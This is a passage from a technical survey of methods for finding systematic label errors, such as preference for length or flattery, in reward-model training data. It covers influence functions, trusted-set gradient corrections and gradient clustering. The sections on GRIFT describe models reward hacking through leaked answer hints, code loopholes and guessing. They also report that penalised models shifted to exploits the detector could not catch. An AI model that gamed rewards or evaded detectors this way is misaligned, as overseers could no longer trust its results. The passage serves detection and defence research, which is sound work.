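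For long answers, even the assumption about true labels is doubtful. Two answers can be identical except for one wrong number, and that number may determine which is better.

Features from earlier training can also resolve the ambiguity, if they separate the true classes more clearly than they separate right labels from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues took features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the human CIFAR labels as if all of them were correct. Trained on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, it classified 95.7% of test images correctly. With the CIFAR-100 labels it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best of four leading methods designed for label errors. Apparently, a linear classifier on these features cannot fit many of the human errors, so it mostly learns the true classes.

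The same features would help much less if the raters' rule were as easy to read from them as the true classes are, which is likely when the rule concerns length. The two worlds also share a pretrained model, so its features favour one world only if we assume they reflect the truth.

Another way to break the tie is to identify the part of the input that causes the errors. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits each input into a part that determines the true label and a part that may influence the annotator's mistakes. It proves that if we can recover the second part, the distribution of the observable data determines the error probabilities. For preference labels, we would need to know that length affects raters' judgements but not the quality of answers. But a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and the labels cannot show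 how much of the raters' preference for longer answers is justified by the extra content.

### When several raters err independently

Repeated labels provide information that single labels do not. For a group of similar examples with two classes, the three unknowns are how often the first class is the true one and the error rate for each class. With one label per example, we observe only the share of labels for the first class. With three labels per example, we observe how often the first class gets zero, one, two or three labels. These four shares add up to 1, so they give three independent numbers, enough to solve for the three unknowns.

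If three independent raters labeled each comparison, all three would choose the shorter answer in 3% of comparisons in the table's case A, 14% in case B and 9% in case C. Repeated labels could therefore distinguish three explanations that look identical with one label per comparison.

*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that, for C classes, 2C − 1 labels per example are necessary and sufficient for identifiability if the labels are independent draws from a mixture with one component per true class. Two classes therefore need 3 labels per example, ten need 19 and a thousand need 1,999. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three labels are enough for any number of classes, but they also require that no class's pattern of labels be a combination of other classes' patterns. To avoid collecting thousands of labels, Nguyen and colleagues generate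 extra ones from each example's nearest neighbours, which again assumes that similar inputs do not share errors.

Even with enough labels, the solution is unique only up to swapping the classes. A 20% error rate produces the same labels as an 80% error rate with the two classes swapped. The second possibility is easy to dismiss in image classification, but harder to dismiss when raters compare answers. Suppose 70% of a large pool of raters choose the longer of two answers. Either the longer answer is better and 30% of raters are wrong, or the shorter one is better and 70% are wrong. More raters would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not show which answer is better.

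If all raters always choose the longer answer, their labels contain no information about quality, and the theorems do not apply. The theorems also fail if something other than the input causes raters to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose the shorter answer is better in every comparison of some kind. Three raters normally choose it, but they label half of the batches under stressful conditions, and then all three choose the longer one. The three raters then always agree with each other, choosing each answer half the time. Anyone who assumes independent errors would conclude that the raters never make mistakes and that the longer answer is better half the time.

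Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how this could happen. Raters often work for the same vendor, with the same schedules, rules and distressing material, and strain might shift their judgements in the same direction. If raters work in groups of n and judgements within each group have a correlation r, a standard formula from survey statistics divides the total number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)r to get the equivalent number of independent raters. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

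The correlation does not change the average shift in preferences, but it makes the shift harder to measure and agreement among raters less reassuring. This hypothesis is untested. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters, and the public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. Testing whether raters' preferences change with exposure to distressing material would require records that only the companies have. The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would check their measures of emotional style in model answers, not the effect of working conditions on raters.

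Some detectors use several models in place of several raters. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, train different kinds of classifier on part of the data and flag a label in the rest if more than half of the classifiers predict a different one. If each of five classifiers independently misses 30% of the wrong labels, the majority vote misses only 16%, but if they all miss the same ones, it misses 30%. Classifiers that learn the same biased rule from the same labels tend to miss the same ones.

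Knowing who provided each label helps if only some labellers are biased. In *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, Dawson and Polikar (2021) train a separate model of each labeller, have every model label the whole dataset, and combine the results. This gives each example several labels without paying for more annotation, so reliable labellers can outvote malicious ones. The method does not protect against a preference that most labellers share.

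### Why detectors still work in practice

Many of the detectors in earlier sections found most of the wrong labels without any trusted data, in settings where one of these assumptions held. Flipping 40% of the labels at random still leaves the correct label as the most common one among similar images. When Peng and Jin made consistent errors as frequent as correct labels, accuracy collapsed. In the human labels for CIFAR-10, the correct label is the most common one for nearly every image. The label-swap audit also started from networks that had learned to recognise animals and vehicles from other labels.

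These assumptions are often reasonable, since most people can tell a cat from a truck. A successful test of a detector supports the assumptions for the dataset tested, but researchers can run such a test only where someone knows the true labels. Results on photographs are therefore weak evidence about comparisons between long chatbot answers, where raters may share a preference for length, a feature the model can easily detect. Evidence that the assumptions hold for these comparisons has to come from outside the observed labels, for example from a careful judge who checks a sample.

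## Comparing gradients with trusted examples

A trusted set is a small set of examples whose labels we take to be correct, perhaps because a careful judge has checked them. A detector can use this set to estimate whether training on a given label makes the model better or worse at reproducing the trusted labels, rather than only comparing that label with others from the same raters.

### From one reweighted example to the influence function

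The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model again without it, which is impractical for thousands of examples. The influence function estimates the effect from gradients. Hampel introduced it in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use it for reward models. The derivation starts from the average training loss L(w):

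1. Give example i a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(w) + ε × (loss on example i). Call the resulting parameters w(ε).
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(w(ε)) + ε g_i(w(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this by ε and set ε to 0. The result is H × dw/dε + g_i = 0, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L. It records how each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. Solving for the change in the parameters gives dw/dε = −H⁻¹g_i.
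4. Let G be the gradient of the average loss on the trusted set. By the chain rule, the trusted loss changes at the rate

influence of example i = −G·H⁻¹g_i

If the influence is positive, giving example i more weight would raise the trusted loss, so the example's label is suspect. Removing example i from the m training examples means setting ε to −1/m, so the predicted change in the trusted loss is G·H⁻¹g_i / m.

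The Hessian makes this computationally demanding. Min and colleagues trained 42 million parameters, so H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They approximated its inverse with a formula that needs only dot products between gradients. They also compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers by shuffling its entries, giving each a random sign and summing them in bins, which roughly preserves dot products. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression reduced storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes and hardly affected the results.

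A simpler method replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product G·g_i. A negative dot product means that a short training step on example i would raise the trusted loss. TracIn sums these dot products over several checkpoints. Ren and colleagues used the same comparison during training in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018). At each step, they weighted the examples in a batch by their dot products with the gradient of a small clean set, and gave no weight to those with negative dot products. AGRA later made a similar comparison, but used a batch from the untrusted training set.

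### One trusted comparison

In the ten comparisons where raters always choose the longer answer, the six right labels push the weights on quality and length by (1, 1) and the four wrong ones by (−1, 1). Suppose a careful judge now labels one new comparison in which the longer answer is worse. This trusted label pushes by (1, −1), and its dot products are

wrong labels: −1 − 1 = −2
right labels: 1 − 1 = 0

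One trusted label is therefore enough to expose all four errors, even though they had positive dot products with the average of the raters' own labels. If the longer answer is better in the trusted comparison, its label pushes by (1, 1), and the dot products are 0 for the wrong labels and 2 for the right ones. The wrong labels still rank below the right ones, but a detector that flags negative dot products would miss them.

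The simple dot product works less well when length is the stronger feature. If length has size 3, the trusted label for a shorter answer pushes by (1, −3). Its dot product is −10 with each wrong label and −8 with each right one. A detector would flag all ten comparisons, mostly because the longer answer won in all of them.

The inverse Hessian corrects this. Without the private features, H has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and 0.6 off it. G·H⁻¹g is then −2.5 for the wrong labels and 0 for the right ones, as it would be if length had size 1. Rescaling a feature changes the gradients and the Hessian in ways that cancel. Strictly, the influence formula applies at the minimum of the training loss, and these gradients come from the start of training. With squared loss, however, this model's Hessian is the same everywhere.

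### Length and flattery in preference data

Min and colleagues tested influence functions on real comparisons with added systematic errors. They trained reward models from the language model Llama-3-8B on 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two answers. For the length experiment, they took 20% of the comparisons and marked the longer answer as the winner in each, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For the flattery experiment, they had two language models rate how sycophantic each answer was, then reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic answer.

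The trusted sets were 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter answer had won and 171 in which the less sycophantic answer had won. Using these sets, the influence score detected reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best of four other scores, the reward model's confidence in the label, reached 0.616 and 0.585. Two of the others, which measured how far a comparison was from the trusted ones in the model's internal features, did little better than chance. The influence score also found more reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false positive rate, although much stronger language models now exist.

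An AUC of 0.80 still leaves many labels to check. To catch 80% of the reversed labels in the length experiment, the detector must also flag 34% of the others. Of the roughly 5,500 labels flagged, only about 790, or 14%, would be reversed. For flattery, the share would be 6%, compared with 4% in the whole dataset.

The results on the original labels are more encouraging. Four people, including two of the researchers, judged flagged comparisons without seeing which answer had won. They found 47 wrong labels, 38 right and 15 ties among the 100 with the highest influence in the length experiment, compared with 13 wrong among 100 random labels. With the trusted set for flattery, 55 of the top 100 were wrong, compared with 33 of 100 random ones. The original raters made these errors, so the method can find errors that nobody planted.

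### What the choice of trusted examples decides

As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect the length errors, and about 100 were enough for flattery, but detection also depended on which comparisons were used. Min and colleagues replaced the trusted set for length with 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, a preference dataset with more varied prompts and answers from a newer model. The AUC fell to 0.620, even though the shorter answer had again won every comparison. When they instead used 3,492 comparisons from the original dataset in which the longer answer had won, the AUC was 0.202, far worse than guessing.

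The values 0.202 and 0.800 add up to about 1, as they would if one trusted set ranked the labels in the reverse order of the other. This can happen even if all the trusted labels are right. When length has size 3, a correct label for a shorter answer pushes by (1, −3) and one for a longer answer pushes by (1, 3), which gives a cosine of −0.8. Real raters also sometimes correctly choose the shorter answer. Those labels have a dot product of −8 with a trusted label for a longer answer, while wrong labels for longer answers have a dot product of 8 with it. With the exact inverse Hessian, both would score 0 in this example. The approximation in the experiment apparently left much of the length direction in place.

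However, the influence score must have used other information as well as length to reach an AUC of 0.80. The shorter answer had originally won about a third of the time, so a rule that flags every win for a longer answer would have an AUC of about 0.64.

Relabelling with a one-sided trusted set can improve accuracy on one group of comparisons while reducing it on another. When Min and colleagues reversed the 9.84% of labels with the highest influence and retrained, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on comparisons won by the shorter answer, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on those won by the longer answer. Across both groups, accuracy rose only from about 47% to 49%. The model trained on the original labels also reached 49%, no better than guessing, so these reward models may have learned little about quality. In the flattery experiment, the same calculation gives a rise from 64% to 70%, compared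 with 68% for the original labels. Some of the evaluation examples had also guided the relabelling, so these gains are probably too favourable.

The researchers built each trusted set for a bias they already suspected, so these experiments do not show that gradients can discover an unknown bias. The trusted labels came from the same dataset's ordinary raters, and no expert checked them. The researchers selected them by which answer had won. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 paper on choosing training comparisons, warns more generally that influence scores measure quality by agreement with the trusted set and may overfit to it.

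A judge could instead check a random sample without suspecting any particular error. For the ten comparisons with length of size 1, the average push from correct labels is (1, 0.2). Its dot product is −0.8 with the push from the raters' wrong labels and 1.2 with the push from their right ones, so the method would work even if nobody had thought of length. Min and colleagues found that using all the validation comparisons worked less well than using only those won by the shorter answer. But ordinary raters also supplied the validation labels, so the result is weak evidence of what independent, careful judgements would achieve.

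### Correcting a labelling rule

Influence scores may be better at correcting a labeler's rule than at finding individual wrong labels. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who labels a few hundred comparisons between two answers, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels thousands. The answers came from HelpSteer2, where people had scored each one for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice and Bob each add up these four scores with their own weights and choose the answer with the higher total. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she marks answers down for verbosity. Bob has five alternative sets of weights, such as 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, and all of them reward verbosity. On average, his labels agreed with Alice's rule on 73% of the 8,218 training comparisons.

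The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed each label's influence on the loss for Alice's comparisons. They treated the half with the higher influence as wrong and the other half as right. A support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two groups, then separated the halves by how the chosen and rejected answers differed in the four scores. The direction of that boundary gave Bob's new weights. These weights raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8 percentage points and the cosine between his weights and hers by 0.45. About 50 of Alice's comparisons were enough. When the researchers used distances between internal features instead of influence, Bob's rule got worse.

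The procedure treats half of Bob's labels as wrong when only 27% are, so at least 46% of its flags are false alarms. It can still recover most of the rule because it estimates only four weights from thousands of labels, and many of the mistakes cancel out. But someone had to choose the four dimensions in advance, and Alice and Bob agree on every score on those dimensions. Real experts and non-experts may also disagree about which answer is correct. The experiment did not test whether a person could learn from such feedback.

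### How reliable are influence estimates?

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, because their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions and training rarely continues until it converges. The standard fixes make the Hessian invertible but change what the formula estimates. Even the exact effect of leaving out one example is hard to determine, because it varies with the random choices made during training. According to *IMU* (2025), Basu and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence estimates depended on a network's architecture, depth, width and regularization, and that the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining.

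Redundancy is a particular problem for systematic errors. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, warns that influence functions may miss groups of examples that affect the model only when the whole group is removed. This happens in an extreme form in the ten comparisons. Without private features and with length of size 1, the model fits all the raters' labels with a weight of 1 on length and 0 on quality. Removing one of the four wrong labels changes nothing, because the other three require the same weights. If we remove all four and retrain from zero, both weights become ½. The influence formula also gives zero for each wrong label, since every gradient is zero once the model fits the labels.

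Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify the data a language model learned something from. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For cases that only the model trained on all the sentences got right, they checked whether the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed from the other model's data.

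For the easiest construction, as in "there are few cars", up to 86% of these sentences did. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a simple word search scored 100%. For facts, it was at most 35%. The plain dot product, normalised for gradient length, was consistently the weakest of the three methods. The other two approximate the Hessian, so leaving it out worsens results in real networks as well as in the toy case.

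Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". With one method, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Similarly, a preference label could get an extreme score because its answers share a topic or style with the trusted ones, not because the rater made the mistake of interest.

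Influence scores helped little in a test on ordinary preference data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) trained a reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries and used 100 held-out comparisons as the reference. Removing the 10% of training examples with the most harmful influence raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, about one standard error on the 1,000 test comparisons. Removing the examples that the plain dot product ranked as most harmful did about as well as removing random ones.

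Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the Hessian matters more for finding harmful examples than helpful ones. The plain dot product was better at finding helpful examples. When they removed the 30% it ranked highest, accuracy fell to chance, compared with 56% when they used influence. But the two methods largely agreed on which examples were most harmful, so the difference in how well they found harmful examples may be noise. The reference labels also came from the same kind of crowd worker as the training labels, and the model saw the summaries without the original posts, so it could not check the summaries' accuracy.

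### Correcting the average gradient

Someone who wants a better model does not necessarily need to know which labels are wrong. If trusted labels show how the average gradient differs from the correct one, training can correct for the difference. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, do this when people have labelled a few comparisons and another model, the teacher, has labelled many. The teacher also labels the comparisons that people have labelled. Each training step uses three average gradients: g_H from the small set with human labels, g_T from the same set with the teacher's labels, and g_N from the large set with the teacher's labels. It follows

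g_T + a(g_H − g_T) + b(g_N − g_T)

The first difference estimates the teacher's bias. The second is zero on average because both sets are random samples from the same population, but it reduces noise by using the large set.

If the teacher's expected gradient differs from the human one by a vector of length B, this combination has a bias of length (1 − a)B. Setting a = 1 removes the bias but makes the step noisy, since the correction relies on few human labels. When the large set is very large, the best compromise is

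a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where n is the number of human labels in the batch and S is the part of the variance in their gradients that the teacher's gradients cannot predict. With B² = 1 and S = 50, the best a is 0.5 for 50 human labels and 0.91 for 500. The algorithm estimates suitable values of a and b during training.

In the ten comparisons, a teacher that always chooses the longer answer pushes by (0.2, 1) on average. A careful judge disagrees about four of them, so the judge's average push differs from the teacher's by (0.8, −0.8). With a = 1, adding this difference to the teacher's average push gives (1, 0.2), the average push of the correct labels. Only the four disagreements contribute to the correction, and nobody has to know that length is the problem.

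Frankel and colleagues tried the method with three smaller reward models as teachers, which disagreed with people mostly about style, such as verbosity and formatting. With human labels for 5% of the comparisons, accuracy was 73% to 78%, compared with 66% for training on those human labels alone and 70% to 72% for an earlier method that fixes *a* at 1. But accuracy also rose to 71% with a teacher whose scoring layer was untrained and which agreed with people only half the time. That teacher's labels should contain almost no useful information, so part of the improvement may have another cause.

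Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate separate error rates for each example. Their data consist of single answers with a positive or negative label, not comparisons. For a given answer, let μ be the probability of a negative label if the answer is good, and ν the probability of a positive label if it is bad. A small network predicts both rates. Pan and colleagues train it so that the noisy labels, once corrected for these rates, match the clean labels of similar answers. The reward model then uses a corrected loss, which for a positive label is

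((1 − ν) × loss for "positive" − μ × loss for "negative") / (1 − μ − ν)

For a negative label, the two losses are swapped, and so are the two rates. With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.4, a positive label counts as 1.2 positive labels and −0.2 negative ones, and a negative label counts as 1.8 negative labels and −0.8 positive ones. A bad answer gets a negative label 60% of the time, so on average it counts as exactly one negative label. The average gradient is therefore the same as with correct labels.

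This requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every answer. If raters approve every long answer, good or bad, then μ = 0 and ν = 1 for long answers, and the formula divides by zero.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM with clean labels for 5% of the training data and artificial errors whose probability varied with the answer. On one dataset, CleanRM explained 34% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 29% for the best of 20 rival methods. Ordinary training did worse than always predicting the average. Using one error rate for all examples reduced CleanRM's 34% to 10%, so knowing where the errors fell mattered here, as well as knowing how many there were.

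A third method corrects errors while the chatbot is learning from rewards. It applies to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) assume that a reward model accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. The gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. In Dr. GRPO, a variant, the gradient from the rewards shrinks by the same factor but keeps its direction for every prompt. The method undoes this shrinkage by subtracting ρ⁺ from each reward and dividing the result by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

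They measured the two rates on 20% of the training problems, whose answers they knew, and used the same rates for all prompts. In Dr. GRPO, the correction then only multiplies the reward part of every update by a constant. This can still help, because it changes the balance between the rewards and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 52.5% to 59.2%.

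However, a constant factor cannot correct a preference for some wrong answers over others. Suppose that ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.3 on average, but the reward model accepts 40% of long wrong answers and no short ones. After the correction, the expected reward is 0.4 for a long wrong answer and −0.4 for a short one. The correction has doubled the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.8, along with the gap between right and wrong answers. El Mansouri and colleagues mention an error of this kind, in which language models acting as judges sometimes accept wrong solutions because of persuasive phrases.

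### When the trusted judges share the bias

All these methods treat the trusted labels as correct. If the judge who checks the ten comparisons also chooses the longer answer every time, the trusted labels have the same average push as the raters' labels, (0.2, 1). Again, no wrong label looks suspicious. If one rater had correctly chosen a shorter answer, that label would have a dot product of −0.8 with this average, and the detector would flag it as an error. The correction in ABC-Align would be zero, because the judge and the teacher would always agree.

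The judge can make some mistakes, though. Consider only trusted comparisons in which the longer answer is worse, and suppose the judge wrongly chooses it in a fraction s of them. The average trusted push is then (1 − 2s) × (1, −1), and its dot product with a rater's wrong label is −2(1 − 2s). With s = 0.2 this is −1.2, and it stays negative as long as s is below one half. The judge therefore needs to be right more than half the time on the comparisons where the raters tend to go wrong. A judge who is right 90% of the time overall could still fall short of this if most of the mistakes are on those comparisons.

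Frankel and colleagues note that language-model judges also tend to favour verbose and sycophantic answers, so replacing the judge with a language model does not avoid the problem. A person who checks the facts in both answers, or compares versions edited to the same length, is less likely to share the raters' preference.

Once a careful judge has relabelled a random sample, counting disagreements can also reveal whether the raters favoured longer answers. Suppose the judge and the raters disagree on 20 comparisons, and the raters chose the longer answer in 16 of them. If the raters were equally likely to err towards the longer or the shorter answer, the chance of them choosing the longer answer in 16 or more would be only 0.6%. This test requires no gradients, but it only works for features that someone has thought to check.

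## Grouping examples by gradient and inspecting the groups

Influence scores require trusted labels before they can rank training examples, but clustering needs outside judgement only at the end. An algorithm groups training examples with similar gradients, then someone reads a few from each group and decides which group is bad. This method suits errors that follow a rule, because their gradients share a component and may end up in the same group. The reader does not have to suspect a particular rule in advance.

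In the ten comparisons where raters always choose the longer answer, the six right labels push by (1, 1) and the four wrong ones by (−1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so an algorithm that forms two groups would separate right labels from wrong ones perfectly. It would form the same groups if a careful judge had corrected the four labels, because the dot products between comparisons would not change. The gradients separate the comparisons into two kinds, but someone has to read a few of each to find out that the raters were wrong about one kind.

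### Gradient Fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models trained with an automatic reward. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards correct answers. The reward serves as the label. It is misleading when the model earns it without solving the task, which is called reward hacking.

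In their mathematics task, the prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and the programming task has a similar loophole. The logic task is multiple choice, so the model can earn the reward by guessing. The written reasoning may look plausible in all three cases, which makes the exploit hard to spot by reading. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

1. Find the five layers that change the model's internal representation of the response most, measured by the cosine between each layer's output and that of the layer before.
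2. Attach adapters to these layers. An adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. Compute the gradient of −log(probability of the response given the prompt) for the adapters only.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers and roughly preserves angles. Divide the result by its length to get the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two groups with K-means, which places two centres so that the squared distances from the fingerprints to their nearest centre have the smallest possible sum.
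5. Have an expert read the 16 responses closest to each centre. The group with more honest responses becomes the honest group.
6. Score every response by its distance from the two centres.

The score is e^(−d_x) / (e^(−d_h) + e^(−d_x)), where d_h and d_x are the squared distances to the honest and exploiting centres. It exceeds one half when the exploiting centre is closer. The squared distance between two fingerprints is 2 minus twice their cosine, so K-means groups responses by gradient agreement. The gradient is computed as if every response were text to imitate, and the reward does not appear in it.

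Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.3 as the expert and did not tell it what the loophole was. To determine which rewarded responses on mathematics and code were exploits, they replaced the hint with a wrong one. They counted a response as honest if the model still answered correctly, and as an exploit otherwise.

GRIFT reached an F1 of about 80% on code and logic at checkpoints throughout training. The next best method, TRACE, reached about 60%. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks whether the model can already give the rewarded answer. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on code. On mathematics, GRIFT scored 77% after five training steps, while the other two methods reached at most 53% and 43% early in training.

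F1 is hard to interpret here because it depends on which class the detector is meant to find, and Wang and colleagues define it only as a comparison of predictions with true labels. By step 300 on code, 81% of responses were exploits, so flagging every response as an exploit would give an F1 of 90% for exploits and 0% for honest responses. The make-up of the groups is easier to interpret. On code, 55% to 59% of the responses in the honest group passed the test with the wrong hint, compared with 9% to 10% in the other group.

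Clustering by gradient also worked better than clustering the hidden representations from the same layers, which gave an F1 of 65% on mathematics at step 5, 12 points below GRIFT. On logic, restricting the gradients to five layers raised F1 by 4 to 10 points over using adapters in every layer, and it was 3.6 times as fast.

### Training on the honest group

Wang and colleagues then stopped training before exploits had become dominant, sampled new responses, and kept only the rewarded ones that GRIFT classified as honest. They trained the model further to imitate these responses. The table shows accuracy on mathematics and code, measured by the wrong-hint test, and accuracy on the logic test set.

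| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| More training on the flawed reward | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Random rewarded responses | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Responses chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Responses chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Training without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

The test sets are small, so GRIFT's lead over TRACE is 9 problems on mathematics and 7 on logic. On code, GRIFT led by 21 problems and was the only selection method that improved on the starting checkpoint.

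Using a detector to penalise the model during training is riskier than using the detector to select examples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that models penalised for detectable exploits ended up with a high rate of undetectable ones.

### When the inspector shares the error

The inspector, GPT-5.3, can misjudge many responses and still identify the right group. On code, it labelled as honest 94% to 100% of the responses it read from the honest group, compared with the 55% to 59% that passed the test. Part of this gap may arise because it read only responses near the centre, while the test percentages appear to cover the whole group. On mathematics, it labelled as honest 31% to 44% of the responses it read from the exploiting group. But it only had to determine which group was better, and its choice matched the test result at every checkpoint.

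Errors that correlate with the groups are more serious. For example, an inspector biased toward long answers would approve both groups in the ten comparisons. The logic results may have a similar problem, because their true labels came from GPT-5, which is closely related to the inspector. If both models miss the same flaws in the reasoning, the F1 will be too high.

Choosing an inspector from a different family of models offers only limited protection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false statement. If they do so individually with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

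p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both are wrong only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations and found about this difference in correlation between same-family and different-family pairs. The share of false statements that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another method of reading the activations, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

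They also propose a check that needs no true labels. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. The check misses cases where both accept the false statement and reject the true one. It would also miss a consistent preference for longer answers, because that preference never produces a contradiction.

Other kinds of automatic judge may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the errors of specialised decision models are correlated with those of language models. The inspector's advantage has to come from better evidence, such as the result of running the code or replacing the hint.

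### When the groups do not match the errors

GRIFT's F1 on mathematics fell from 77% at step 5 to 16% at step 20, when 92% of responses were exploits. Wang and colleagues attribute this to K-means tending to form groups of similar size. The algorithm searches for the split with the largest value of q(1 − q)d², where q is the share of examples in one group and d is the distance between the two centres. When 8% of responses are honest, separating them from the exploits gives 0.074d². Suppose the responses also differ in some unrelated way that divides them evenly, with centres a distance e apart. That split gives 0.25e², which is the larger value if e is more than 0.54d.

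If every label is wrong in the same way, there may be no second group to find. An inspector could still discover the error by reading a random sample, but the gradients would not help.

Clustering can also group examples by topic. Suppose half of the ten comparisons are about cooking and half about law, with three right labels and two wrong ones in each half. If each topic adds its own component of size 2 to the push, the squared distance is 8 between the two topics and 4 between right and wrong labels. K-means would then separate cooking from law. Both groups would contain 40% wrong labels, so the inspector would have no reason to reject either group.

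Using four groups would solve the problem in this example but double the reading. In practice, nobody knows the right number in advance. On logic, the fingerprints formed roughly two clusters at step 10 and three at step 25, and forcing them into two groups lowered F1. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) sorted the gradients of a language model's predictions into 400 groups to find the skills the model had learned, not its errors.

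The last-layer identity explains why subject matter has such an effect, since it multiplies agreement between the prediction errors by agreement between the features. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) uses both factors. It transforms the gradients of test examples so that their dot products approximate influence, then applies K-means to find groups that a model gets wrong for the same reason. One version keeps splitting groups until it finds a large one with low accuracy, so nobody has to read every group, but this requires correct test labels.

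A small group may also be unusual but correctly labelled. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds, mostly against their usual backgrounds. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) recovered the combinations of bird and background much better from gradients than from image features. With K-means, agreement with the true groups was 0.72 for gradients and 0.39 for features, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), a related score flagged about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds and at most 7.3% of the others.

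Zeng and colleagues want to give such minorities more weight in training and to discard mislabelled examples, which they expect to have isolated gradients. That expectation is reasonable for scattered errors, but systematic errors could form their own cluster, and the method would then give them more weight.

### Removing the minority without inspection

Several methods need no inspector because they assume that bad examples are a minority. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) is designed for corrupted examples that resemble one another. It trains a model, subtracts the mean gradient from each example's gradient, and finds the direction along which the centered gradients vary most. It then removes the examples furthest from the mean along this direction and repeats the process.

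The same score can be computed for the ten comparisons at the start of training. The mean push is (0.2, 1). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, 0) for the six right labels and (−1.2, 0) for the four wrong ones. Their scores, the squared distances along the main direction, are 0.64 and 1.44, so the method would remove the wrong labels first. If a judge had corrected those four labels, the remainders would be (0, 0.8) and (0, −1.2) and the scores would be the same, so the method would remove the four corrected labels first.

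When bad examples are rare, the approach can work well. Diakonikolas and colleagues added malicious examples equal to 1% of a spam dataset. Their method kept the error rate at or below 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other filters and 3% without the malicious examples. Filters based on the loss often failed because similar corrupted examples can have a lower loss than real ones. With 3% malicious examples, error reached 13.5% after two rounds of removal, because some bad examples became detectable only after others were removed. A third round reduced it to at most 7.4%. A related method, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), looks for a dominant direction in a network's hidden representations instead of its gradients.

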